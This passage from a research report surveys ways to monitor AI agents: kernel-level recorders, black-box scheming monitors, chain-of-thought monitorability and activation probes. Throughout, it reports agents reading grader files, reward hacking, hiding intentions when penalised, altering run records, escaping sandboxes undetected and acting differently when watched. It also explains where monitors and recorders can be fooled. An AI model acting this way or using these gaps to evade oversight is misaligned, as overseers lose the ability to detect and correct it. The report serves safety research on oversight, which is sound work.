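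### Measured detection

Bühler and colleagues did measure detection, using AgentSpy, which applies fixed rules to system calls without a second model. The rules flag an agent that reads secrets such as private keys, changes files outside its working folder, runs programs from untrusted places, gains extra privileges, or contacts a server that isn't on the task's allowed list.

The test of AgentSpy used five attacks delivered through skills, one each for data theft, data destruction, denial of service, malware and backdoors. Each task ran five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs that contained the instruction, and AgentSpy caught 14 of the 18. All four misses were backdoor attacks. The backdoor changed something inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work and would do harm only later. None of the other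 32 runs set off an alarm, but with so few runs the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The system record also exposed cheating, similar to the edited-test example, that the passing test results did not show. Bühler and colleagues looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the benchmark's tests. In six of them, all with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent had read the files used to grade it. In two, it had run the benchmark's own solution.

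Rules like these work best when misconduct involves actions that ordinary work does not. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suggest that much misconduct won't involve such actions. They collected 4,047 agent sessions, averaging about 3,500 system events each. Even on the kernel measurements that best separated harmful from benign sessions, the median sessions of each kind looked the same, and differences appeared only among the most extreme sessions. Detectors generally did better when they had the agent's transcript and tool descriptions as well as the kernel events.

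AgentSight's developers have since moved from observing agents' actions to blocking them. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that enforces rules inside the operating system and tells the agent why an action failed. On 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it, and added 1.9% to 8.4% to running time. It is designed for rules about events and sequences of events, which made up 45% of the rules its developers collected. Rules about what a file should contain need other tools.

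### Who can reach the recorder

An agent usually runs with its user's privileges, which may be enough to alter the harness's log. Investigators can look for signs of tampering by comparing separate records of the same activity. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) notes that OpenClaw, an open-source agent, records tool calls in both a session transcript and separate log files, so a call that appears only in the logs may mean that someone edited the transcript. This check fails if the agent can edit both records.

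Kernel events are harder to falsify because the agent's own software doesn't write them. Zheng and colleagues call the boundaries they monitor "tamper-proof", which is true only while the agent lacks administrator rights. The project's documentation, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, describes a sensible setup in which the probes have those rights and the agent runs as a normal user. But some operators give agents much broader rights. An agent that gained control of the kernel could interfere with any monitor there. Garfinkel and Rosenblum saw the same weakness in kernel-based intrusion detectors. Cui and colleagues explicitly assume that the kernel and the privileged program that loads the monitor remain trustworthy.

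The stored record also needs protection. By default, AgentSight saves each recorded session to a file in the current folder, on the same machine as the agent. An operator who expects a hostile agent would want to send the record to another computer as AgentSight creates it. AgentSight can already do this for the model calls it captures.

Running the agent in a virtual machine does not protect the recorder if the recorder runs there too. AgentSpy uses a virtual machine to protect the host computer from the agent, but it records system calls inside that machine and copies the results out at the end. Livewire's detector ran outside the virtual machine it monitored. King and colleagues ran their recorder inside the agent's container, a lighter form of separation, and acknowledge that a malicious agent could in principle interfere with it. The attempt would appear in the log, but their detectors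 do not yet look for it.

AgentSight's eBPF probes cannot follow agents built into code editors such as Cursor. For those agents, AgentSight reads the session files that the agent's software writes, so it relies on the agent's own log, which it was meant to avoid.

### Monitors that read actions without reasoning

Even when the record is complete and unaltered, a monitor still has to judge it. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how well a language model can detect scheming from the user's messages, the tool calls and their outputs, without seeing the agent's reasoning. They define scheming as pursuing misaligned goals while actively deceiving the people in charge.

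Real examples of scheming are scarce, so the researchers generated their own from a written definition, much as Anthropic generated training data for its Constitutional Classifiers. They used two methods, each producing 1,000 transcripts, half scheming and half benign. In STRIDE, one model writes an entire transcript, including the tools' replies, and a second model rates its realism out of ten. Transcripts that score below seven go back for revision. In Gloom, two models write the transcript turn by turn, with one acting as the agent and the other simulating the computer.

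The researchers then had to discard bad examples while keeping the hard ones. A filter that had to detect scheming unaided would also discard any scheming it missed, so they gave it each scheming agent's instructions. The filter then only had to confirm that the agent had followed them.

"Training" here mostly meant choosing instructions for existing models. Storf and colleagues tried 15 prompts with each of three models, asking for a suspicion score from 1 to 10. They tested the best combinations on 7,500 runs in which GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worked with real code and tools in closed test environments. In half of these runs, the agent also received a secret harmful task, such as disabling a log that overseers rely on, and a program verified that the agent succeeded.

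They measured performance only at false-alarm rates up to 20%, since a monitor with more false alarms would be useless:

partial AUROC = (1 / 0.2) × ∫ D(f) df, from f = 0 to 0.2

D(f) is the detection rate at false-alarm rate f, so the result is the average detection rate over that range. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one scores 0.1. The monitors chosen using Gloom and STRIDE data scored 0.853 and 0.866.

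Synthetic examples were therefore good enough to select a monitor that works on more realistic runs. The scores are still an optimistic guide to everyday use. They average performance over false-alarm rates up to 20%, so they are a poor measure of performance at the much lower rates that a monitor for rare misconduct needs. The agents were also following instructions to misbehave. Storf and colleagues could not tell a failed attempt from no attempt, so they excluded the secret tasks that the agents did not complete, about 49% of the total.

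Further rewriting of the best prompts, by people or by software, usually left the test score unchanged or lowered it. Even a prompt chosen and refined on 1,000 runs from the test environments scored only 0.81, so unrealistic training data is probably not the main obstacle to higher scores. Storf and colleagues suggest that monitoring from the outside may itself limit the score.

One of their synthetic transcripts shows what such a limit could look like. An agent evaluating two models finds duplicate questions in a safety test, 58 in all. It removes the duplicates, always keeping the version marked as easier, and reports the change as an improvement in data quality. Every step is in the record, but a careless, honest engineer might have done the same. In the real test runs, monitors similarly often missed harmful actions that had a plausible technical justification.

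Knowing why an agent acted can also make an alarming action look less sinister. Bühler and colleagues cite a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent uploaded data to a public website without permission. In a system log, this would look like theft, but the agent already had the correct data and made the upload to get a web address it could cite.

Storf and colleagues left out the agent's reasoning, where a purpose might appear, for several reasons. Further training can make a chain of thought illegible, a model's explanation does not always match how it reached a decision, and future models may reason without producing readable text. A monitor that never relied on reasoning would keep working in all of these cases. When they did give monitors the reasoning, detection improved in runs where the agent wrote about its secret task but left no sign of it in its tool calls,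 though they do not say by how much.

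## OpenAI's reasoning monitor: reading the chain of thought

A monitor that reads only an agent's actions has to infer their purpose. In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a monitor could find that purpose in the agent's chain of thought. They prompted a less capable language model, with no special training for the task, to read a stronger model's reasoning on coding tasks and flag reward hacking.

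*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's result as highly reliable detection. Korbak and colleagues cite the OpenAI study as evidence that a monitor that reads reasoning can catch misbehaviour better than one that reads only actions. METR's experiments with GPT-5 later showed the same advantage.

A weak monitor can do this partly because models have often been blunt about what they are doing, and recognising a blunt statement takes much less skill than devising a hack. Korbak and colleagues quote reasoning such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", as well as a model that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

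The bluntness probably comes from how developers train reasoning models. During reinforcement learning, they reward a model for its final answer and usually don't grade the reasoning that led to it. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to activations because training shapes both only through their contribution to the answer. Both may therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, including an intention to misbehave.

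### Penalising what the monitor finds

Developers may be tempted to use a monitor this effective in training, for example by lowering the reward whenever it finds a plan to edit a test. The model can then recover the lost reward either by leaving the tests alone or by editing them without writing about it. The monitor can't distinguish these two changes from the reasoning alone.

Baker and colleagues tried making the monitor's verdict part of the reward. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites their study as concluding that penalising particular content in the reasoning pushes models to hide bad intentions rather than change their behaviour. This is worse than a poor monitor from the start, because the cheating continues while alarms become rarer, and the developer may mistake the drop in alarms for success. Wong and colleagues found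 much the same with monitors that read a small model's outputs or activations.

Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes only the most direct pressure. Korbak and colleagues describe several indirect routes:

- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may also change the reasoning.
- People who rate answers may see the reasoning too, and their preferences can then shape later training.
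- A developer may use the monitor to find and fix loopholes in its training tasks. Over many training runs, this could favour models whose cheating the monitor misses.

For a similar reason, Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing raw reasoning to users. Users could report problems they notice, but the developer would have a legal and commercial motive to make the reasoning look harmless. They also don't call for an absolute ban on training the reasoning directly. They think a developer might reasonably do so if it made a model much safer and monitoring only slightly less effective.

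### Two reasons a model might reason in writing

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect a chain of thought to reveal misconduct. Hard tasks may require written reasoning, and models may tend to reason openly even when they don't need to.

The necessity argument rests on the structure of the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all leading models. A transformer has a fixed stack of layers, and information moves up through them as the network computes each token. A later layer's result can reach an earlier layer only if the model writes a token, which then enters the bottom of the stack as new input, so the chain of thought serves as working memory.

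Suppose, for example, that a network can carry out ten dependent steps in one pass through its layers, and a plan takes 200. The model then needs about twenty passes, and it has to write down intermediate results to carry them from one pass to the next. If the most serious misconduct needs long plans like this, some trace of the plan has to appear in the text.

A model could in principle give ordinary words private meanings, which would make its reasoning trace illegible. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't do this, because they learned from human text and tend to use words as people do. But they acknowledge that on a hard task, a model could write down only the innocent part of its reasoning, and that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning.

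A chain of thought is reliable evidence only while the model cannot do the task without it, just as the robust signatures of Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues are reliable only while the Windows kernel needs the fields they check. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues could assume that the kernel's code, and therefore the set of essential fields, would stay the same. But developers replace their models every few months, and each new model may not need reasoning that its predecessor needed.

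The propensity argument applies to tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Editing a test takes little planning, so a model that announces the edit does so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues do not consider this habit robust, and they are unsure how much the success of reasoning monitors depends on it. The models that UK AISI caught cheating on cybersecurity tasks often wrote nothing about it.

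Ordinary training can weaken the habit further. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) reports that models' reasoning became less monitorable after they were trained to adopt a persona, even though the training did not teach concealment or evasion. Prompts that asked for transparency could improve monitorability, which fits the idea that the models had changed a habit rather than lost an ability.

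### Measuring monitorability

Researchers need a quantitative measure to track any of this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released in December 2025, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict a chosen property of an agent's actions. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses a broader definition that covers whether people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

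Guan and colleagues test three kinds of property:

- **Outcome:** what the model produced, such as code that cheats.
- **Process:** how the model got there, such as whether it used a particular theorem in a mathematics problem.
- **Influence:** why the model answered as it did, such as whether it relied on a hint.

Influence is the hardest to score, since no label in the data records why a model gave an answer. Guan and colleagues get around this by experiment. They run the same question with and without the hint, and compare how often the model picks the hinted answer. Bürger and colleagues set out the calculation. Let p₁ be the rate with the hint and p₀ the rate without it. At least this fraction of the hinted answers must be due to the hint:

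R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If π is the fraction of those answers whose reasoning admits the influence, the score is

M = π / R, with a maximum of 1

Suppose a model picks option A 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. Then R is 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, so the hint must have influenced at least three quarters of the A answers. If the model credits the hint in its reasoning for only 30% of the A answers, M is 0.4.

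M measures only sensitivity, the share of real influences that show up in the text. A monitor that claimed to see an influence everywhere would score perfectly. Guan and colleagues therefore also measure how often the monitor correctly reports that nothing happened, and combine the two rates in a metric called g-mean²:

g-mean² = sensitivity × true-negative rate

A monitor that flags everything scores 0, as does one that flags nothing. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25.

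These estimates are noisy. If a researcher keeps only the questions on which a hint seems to have a large effect, some of those effects will be due to chance, and the researcher will underestimate M. To avoid this, Bürger and colleagues choose the questions with one batch of 1,000 responses and score them with another. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (2026), Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of their datasets and a new filter for cases dominated by noise.

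### Necessary reasoning that leaves out the cause

Many known failures of reasoning monitors involve easy questions. A model asked a multiple-choice question can reach an answer before it writes anything, then write a justification. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that this explains the failures, and that reasoning can be monitored when the model needs it to reach the answer.

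Bürger and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models with up to 31 billion parameters, using problems that are hard to answer without working through them. In one, the model reads a patient's details and laboratory results and chooses among ten thyroid conditions. The researchers counted the reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly without it. They then removed one detail at a time from the patient's record and checked how the answers changed.

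For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never cited either detail in its reasoning. Models often copy out all the patient's details at the start, so the researchers counted a detail as cited only if the model used it in its argument.

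The model may have used the text for something else, such as converting units, and taken the patient's sex into account separately at the end. To check, Bürger and colleagues took reasoning that the model had written when the prompt lacked the detail, and found the point at which it settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, left the model's internal state for the reasoning unchanged, and made it answer at once. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence must therefore have passed through the reasoning, even though the reasoning did not mention it.

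This is a problem for the simple version of the necessity argument, because a monitor may miss what it is looking for even when the model needs to write out its reasoning. But a slight bias spread across a diagnosis is quite different from a plan to sabotage a server. Bürger and colleagues suspect that reasoning becomes monitorable once the property in question takes up many consecutive steps of its own. They think Emmons and colleagues, who found nearly perfect monitoring, were probably testing that kind of case. Bürger and colleagues used harmless tasks and fairly small models in their experiments, so how much dedicated reasoning real misconduct takes is still unknown.

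### What changes as models improve

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) looks for the causes of declining monitorability using two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can solve problems without a chain of thought, which helps show whether it needs one. The second is controllability, or how well a model can follow instructions about what its reasoning should contain, which helps show whether it could conceal something.

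Pretraining affects the first measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers measure its success by perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. Developers want pretraining to lower perplexity, so a developer who never penalises the chain of thought could still produce a model that needs less of it.

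Some changes in architecture have the same effect. Davies and Bearman mention media reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a "looped transformer", although OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. A looped transformer passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. In the invented example above, a network that looped four times could carry out forty steps per pass. It would then need about five passes instead of twenty for the 200-step plan, which would leave a monitor that much less to read.

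*Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* reports that controllability rose during reinforcement learning in models of Astra's class. A model trained on reasoning written by a more controllable model also became more controllable.

Earlier evidence was more comforting. OpenAI found that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought. Larger models were somewhat better at it, but further training after pretraining made models worse. By September, according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI was reporting that Astra had substantially more control than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control than Claude Mythos Preview when given the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found no increase from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon after adjusting for the length of the reasoning.

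OpenAI acknowledges that controllability is an imperfect guide to monitorability. A model that can leave something out of its reasoning when told to may never do so on its own. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) reports that the relationship between controllability and monitorability varies from test to test. Scores on current benchmarks also depend partly on whether a model can break its habit of opening its reasoning in a certain way. A low score may therefore reflect that habit rather than a general inability to conceal, which makes the earlier results less reassuring.

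Korbak and colleagues worried that rewarding shorter reasoning would lead models to skip important steps. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that the harm is not inevitable. The experiments did not include long agent tasks with hidden objectives, because even models with 32 billion parameters could not complete them reliably.

Direct measurements of Astra are consistent with the pessimistic reading of OpenAI's study. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Astra's model card reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability compared to previous models". Even a monitor with the full context did worse on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths. Tomek Korbak, who had by then joined OpenAI, wrote that he was "deeply worried" by the trend and that reasoning monitoring "has no good substitute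 now".

### UK AISI's findings in December 2026

In December, UK AISI, which tests models before their release, published its own evidence that monitorability is declining. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), reaches the same conclusion. The figures below come from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the findings by the Chinese news site Ifeng.

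The institute gave models mathematics problems to solve without writing out any working. It rated each problem's difficulty by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems rated at about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could solve problems rated at about 6 minutes.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* found a similar figure with a more varied set of tasks. It estimates that the tasks Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning are between 8 minutes and an hour long, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task in the set. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

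The necessity argument therefore applies to fewer tasks than before, because models can now do the easier ones without writing out their reasoning. A scheme that would take a capable person a few minutes to think through no longer has to leave any trace in Astra's reasoning, though one that would take days probably still does. However, 40 minutes of mathematics may not translate into 40 minutes of covert planning, because mathematics problems are self-contained, while an agent working on a computer has to react to results it could not predict.

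UK AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models omit things without being told to.

In another experiment, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what an agent can reach and do. The monitor read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected version of the sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unreleased model code-named DERWENT, whose developer the institute did not identify.

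These figures apply to a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off, and the institute excluded the 64% of runs in which the model refused. If all the other runs counted as attempts, unnoticed escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

The 45% is the share of all attempts, including failed ones, in which the model escaped undetected, not the share of escapes that the monitor missed. It can therefore rise when a model gets better at escaping, even if the monitor catches the same share of escapes. If a monitor misses half of all escapes, a model that escapes in 20 of 100 attempts would score 10%, and one that escapes in 80 would score 40%. The result for Mythos 5.2 probably reflects both a model that is better at escaping and a less effective monitor. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

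This monitor had no access to reasoning, so the experiment suggests what monitoring could still catch if reasoning monitors stopped working, and why a developer would not want to rely on tool calls alone. It does not measure how well reasoning monitors work.

Some models also behave differently when they suspect someone is watching. Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after learning of a monitor. A test in which the model knows about the monitor may therefore give a different result from one in which it doesn't, even if the model has no intent to deceive.

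The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to disguise or that takes long reasoning. It saw no sign that the trends would reverse by themselves.

### Reading the text and trusting it

Davies and Bearman break reasoning monitoring down into five conditions, each of which depends on the ones before it. For each, they propose something that developers should report:

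| What has to be true | How it can fail | What developers could report |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons in text and needs to | It works the problem out internally | Outside access to raw reasoning and to details of the architecture |
| People can read the text | The reasoning drifts into shorthand | An average legibility rating |
| The text matches the computation | The model justifies an answer it had already reached | Results from several tests of faithfulness |
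| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is too weak, or colludes with the model | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| Reasoning adds something to actions | The two kinds of monitor perform equally well | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

Legibility is still, on the whole, the great advantage of this layer. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning as legible and informative, though harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. But the semantic gap is starting to appear here too. When OpenAI published a case of agents that had interfered with its monitoring, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. Davies and Bearman presume that readers would have struggled with the original. They suggest having a language model rate the legibility of reasoning from 0 to 4, after checking its ratings against people's.

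A chain of thought that reads well can still be false, and different kinds of falsehood need different tests. To find justifications written after the fact, researchers plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Sometimes the model needs to write tokens in order to compute, but what the words say has little effect on the answer. Researchers can detect this by altering or deleting part of the reasoning and checking whether the answer stays the same. A model might also encode information in its choice of words. If so, rewording the text while keeping its apparent meaning should make the model do worse. No single test finds all three problems, and none of the three leading American developers reports all three tests.

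The monitor may also accept a plausible excuse in the chain of thought, which is written by the system it is judging. Davies and Bearman point out that this can happen even when the agent is not trying to mislead and has simply convinced itself. A monitor that reads only tool calls is not exposed to the excuse, so they want developers to include biased reasoning when comparing monitors with and without access to the chain of thought.

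A reasoning monitor can have the same protection against tampering as Anthropic's classifiers, since it is a separate model on the developer's servers. The transcript it reads is more exposed, because an agent that could forge its own transcript could feed the monitor false reasoning without altering the monitor itself. Ifeng reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter records of their own runs. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had succeeded in tampering with it.

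Almost all of these measurements come from the developers. Davies and Bearman compared what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October 2026. Each of their five indicators appeared in at least one company's reports, but no company covered all five, and differences in method made it hard to compare models across companies. OpenAI has published detection rates with and without reasoning most consistently, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking.

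Outsiders need the raw reasoning to check such figures, but developers have reasons to withhold it. Competitors could train on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the model leaves out of its answer. Davies and Bearman therefore propose giving access to a limited group, such as accredited researchers, governments and evaluators who work inside the companies. METR has already received raw reasoning from internal models under agreed terms. Outsiders may find it harder to get architectural details, which would help them judge whether a model still needs to reason in writing. Anthropic says it would generally seek to share these details with evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment, but warns of a high risk of leaks.

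## Probes for reward hacking and misuse: reading activations

A model computes activations for every token it produces, even if it leaves a plan out of its chain of thought, so a probe that reads activations can keep working on a model that writes little or no reasoning. The probe can also score a request before the model starts to reply. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

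Google DeepMind uses probes to detect people who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, has built probes for reward hacking by agents. Tampering is a fairly small concern because a probe is part of the software that runs the model, which users and agents cannot normally access. It is harder to tell what a probe's score means and whether a threshold that worked in testing will work in use.

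### Training and scoring a linear probe

Each layer of a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, usually thousands of them. The simplest kind of probe, a linear probe, gives every number in the list a weight. Researchers build one as follows:

1. They collect example texts and label each one 1 if it shows the behaviour they want to detect and 0 if it does not.
2. They run the model on the texts and save the activations, h, from one layer, often near the middle.
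3. They adjust the weights, w, and a constant called the bias, b, until the probe's scores match the labels as closely as possible.
4. They score new text with the same formula:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The term w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. The sigmoid converts the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.5. Then

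w·h + b = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.4

and sigmoid(0.4) is about 0.60. A threshold of 0.5 would raise an alarm, and a threshold of 0.7 would not.

The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score depends on how far an activation lies along it. Researchers can also find such a direction without the training in step 3. They average the activations from the bad and good examples separately, then subtract one average from the other. This is called the difference in means.

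### From token scores to one verdict

A probe scores every token, but an operator usually needs one verdict on a whole prompt or transcript. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways to combine the scores, and the choice mattered a great deal for long inputs.

Suppose a probe scores each token in a 1,000-token transcript. Ten consecutive tokens belong to a harmful request and score 4 before the sigmoid, and the other 990 score −1. If a combined score above 0 raises an alarm, averaging misses the request because the average is −0.95. Taking the highest score catches it, but would also flag a harmless transcript in which one stray token scored 4. Longer transcripts are more likely to contain such a token.

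A rolling average handles both cases. The probe averages the scores in each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The harmful request still scores 4, while the stray token and its nine neighbours average −0.5. An exponential moving average, a similar method, gives half the weight to each new token and half to everything before it. It reacts faster, but a stray token would push it to 1.5 and raise a false alarm.

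In tests on Gemini, a linear probe that averaged over the whole input missed 99.1% of attacks in very long prompts. With an exponential moving average instead, the miss rate fell to 1.7%, but the probe flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security.

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. It first passes the activations through a small neural network, giving a vector y for each token, and then computes

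score = Σ a_j (v·y_j), where a_j = exp(q·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_k)

Both v and q are learned. The term v·y_j measures how suspicious token j is, and a_j is its share of the total weight. The shares add up to 1 over the whole input, so a million ordinary tokens can outweigh a few harmful ones. A basic attention probe missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues chose for further study a version that computes the weighted average within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of the long attacks.

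### Google DeepMind's misuse probes for Gemini

These probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. Kramár and colleagues focused on cyberattacks because harmful requests in that area closely resemble defensive security work and also resemble ordinary programming.

The training data included short attack requests that security experts had written or selected, and a sample of ordinary traffic with personal information removed. It also included synthetic conversations of several turns and harmless questions that look like attacks, such as how hackers breached the credit agency Equifax in 2017. It left out very long prompts because training on them cost 22 times as much.

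Kramár and colleagues deliberately made the test data different from the training data. The ordinary long prompts, for example, averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. They used the same validation data to set its threshold, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. As a baseline, they had Gemini models classify the same prompts.

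| Test | Linear probe, simple average | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms: harmless security conversations | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Misses: short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
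| Misses: long attacks | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses: attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Misses: known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses: new automated jailbreaks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The chosen probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short attacks and better on long ones, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It did much worse on new jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

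The paper is inconsistent about which monitor was best overall. According to its text, one version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but in its results table, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have slightly lower weighted error than every probe. The difference is probably not meaningful, since the margins of error are wide.

A false-alarm rate of 0.7% would be too high for blocking prompts automatically, because the probe would wrongly flag 7,000 of every million ordinary prompts. Since it takes so little compute, the probe is more useful for deciding which prompts a monitor that needs more compute should read.

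Google researchers automated part of the search for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the best performed about as well as the researchers' own. Google DeepMind has since put misuse probes into the public versions of Gemini. The published tests cover only prompts, so they do not show how well a probe would detect harm in Gemini's replies or partway through an agent's work.

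### Goodfire's probes for reward hacking

In September 2026, Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* applied probes to misconduct by the model itself. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark.

Those rates reflect a broad definition. Goodfire's examples include copying a solution from memory after being told to solve the problem independently, but also recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. An agent might reason about hidden tests and still write an honest solution, so the figures are not comparable with those from Zhong and colleagues' impossible tasks, where every pass was a violation.

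Goodfire found its signal by taking the difference in means on simple synthetic examples of code. To check what the signal represented, the researchers looked for the internet texts that activated it most strongly. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than to be fast. Another described a program that was supposed to turn aerial photographs into maps and back, but cheated by hiding information in the maps.

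Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch reward hacking that language models miss when they read the chain of thought. The company considers it too slow and expensive to have a second language model judge every run. A probe can score a run in progress, so a developer could pause an agent in the middle of a hack. The probe's alarms could also reveal broken or impossible training tasks, which the developer could fix before continuing.

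When reward hacking is common, a larger share of a probe's alarms are correct. If 500 of 1,000 runs contain reward hacking, a probe that catches 80% of them and flags 5% of the other runs raises 400 correct alarms and 25 false ones, so 94% of its alarms are correct. The same probe may be a poor way to find rare misconduct in a finished product, because most of its alarms there would be false.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a platform for understanding and designing models, and lists monitoring models in use among the platform's purposes. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership. Goodfire's commercial interest is a reason to want independent tests, particularly of the claim that probes catch what competing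 methods miss.

Other research supports the finding that activations contain a signal of reward hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* describes classifiers that score each token and that distinguished reward hacking from benign behaviour in several model families. The signal often appeared early in a response and lasted through the model's reasoning.

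Whether a probe is worth using depends on the task. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, a small experiment published on the forum LessWrong, trained a model with half a billion parameters on arithmetic problems graded by a program with a planted flaw. Probes detected the cheating almost perfectly, but so did simple checks on the text of the answers. The model learned only crude hacks, so the experiment does not show how the two methods compare on subtle ones.

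### What a score means

A probe's score measures how closely an activation resembles the activations from its training examples of misconduct. Those examples may also share a topic, a writing style or a source, and nothing in the training procedure specifies which shared feature the researchers want the probe to detect.

In Goodfire's check, the texts that activated the signal most strongly are about gaming a measurement, which is good evidence that the signal represents something more general than a coding habit. But those texts only describe cheating. A probe that responds to both descriptions and acts of cheating could flag an agent that reads a report about reward hacking, or one that considers a shortcut and rejects it. Similarly, the Gemini probe's false alarms are concentrated in harmless prompts about security, which share a topic with the attacks.

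Labels can introduce a different error. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies how to train monitors for reward hacking in code, describes an earlier approach that labelled each response by whether it came from a model trained to hack or from a control model. A probe trained on these labels could score well by detecting which model produced the response. It might then flag an honest answer from the hacking model or miss a hack by the control.

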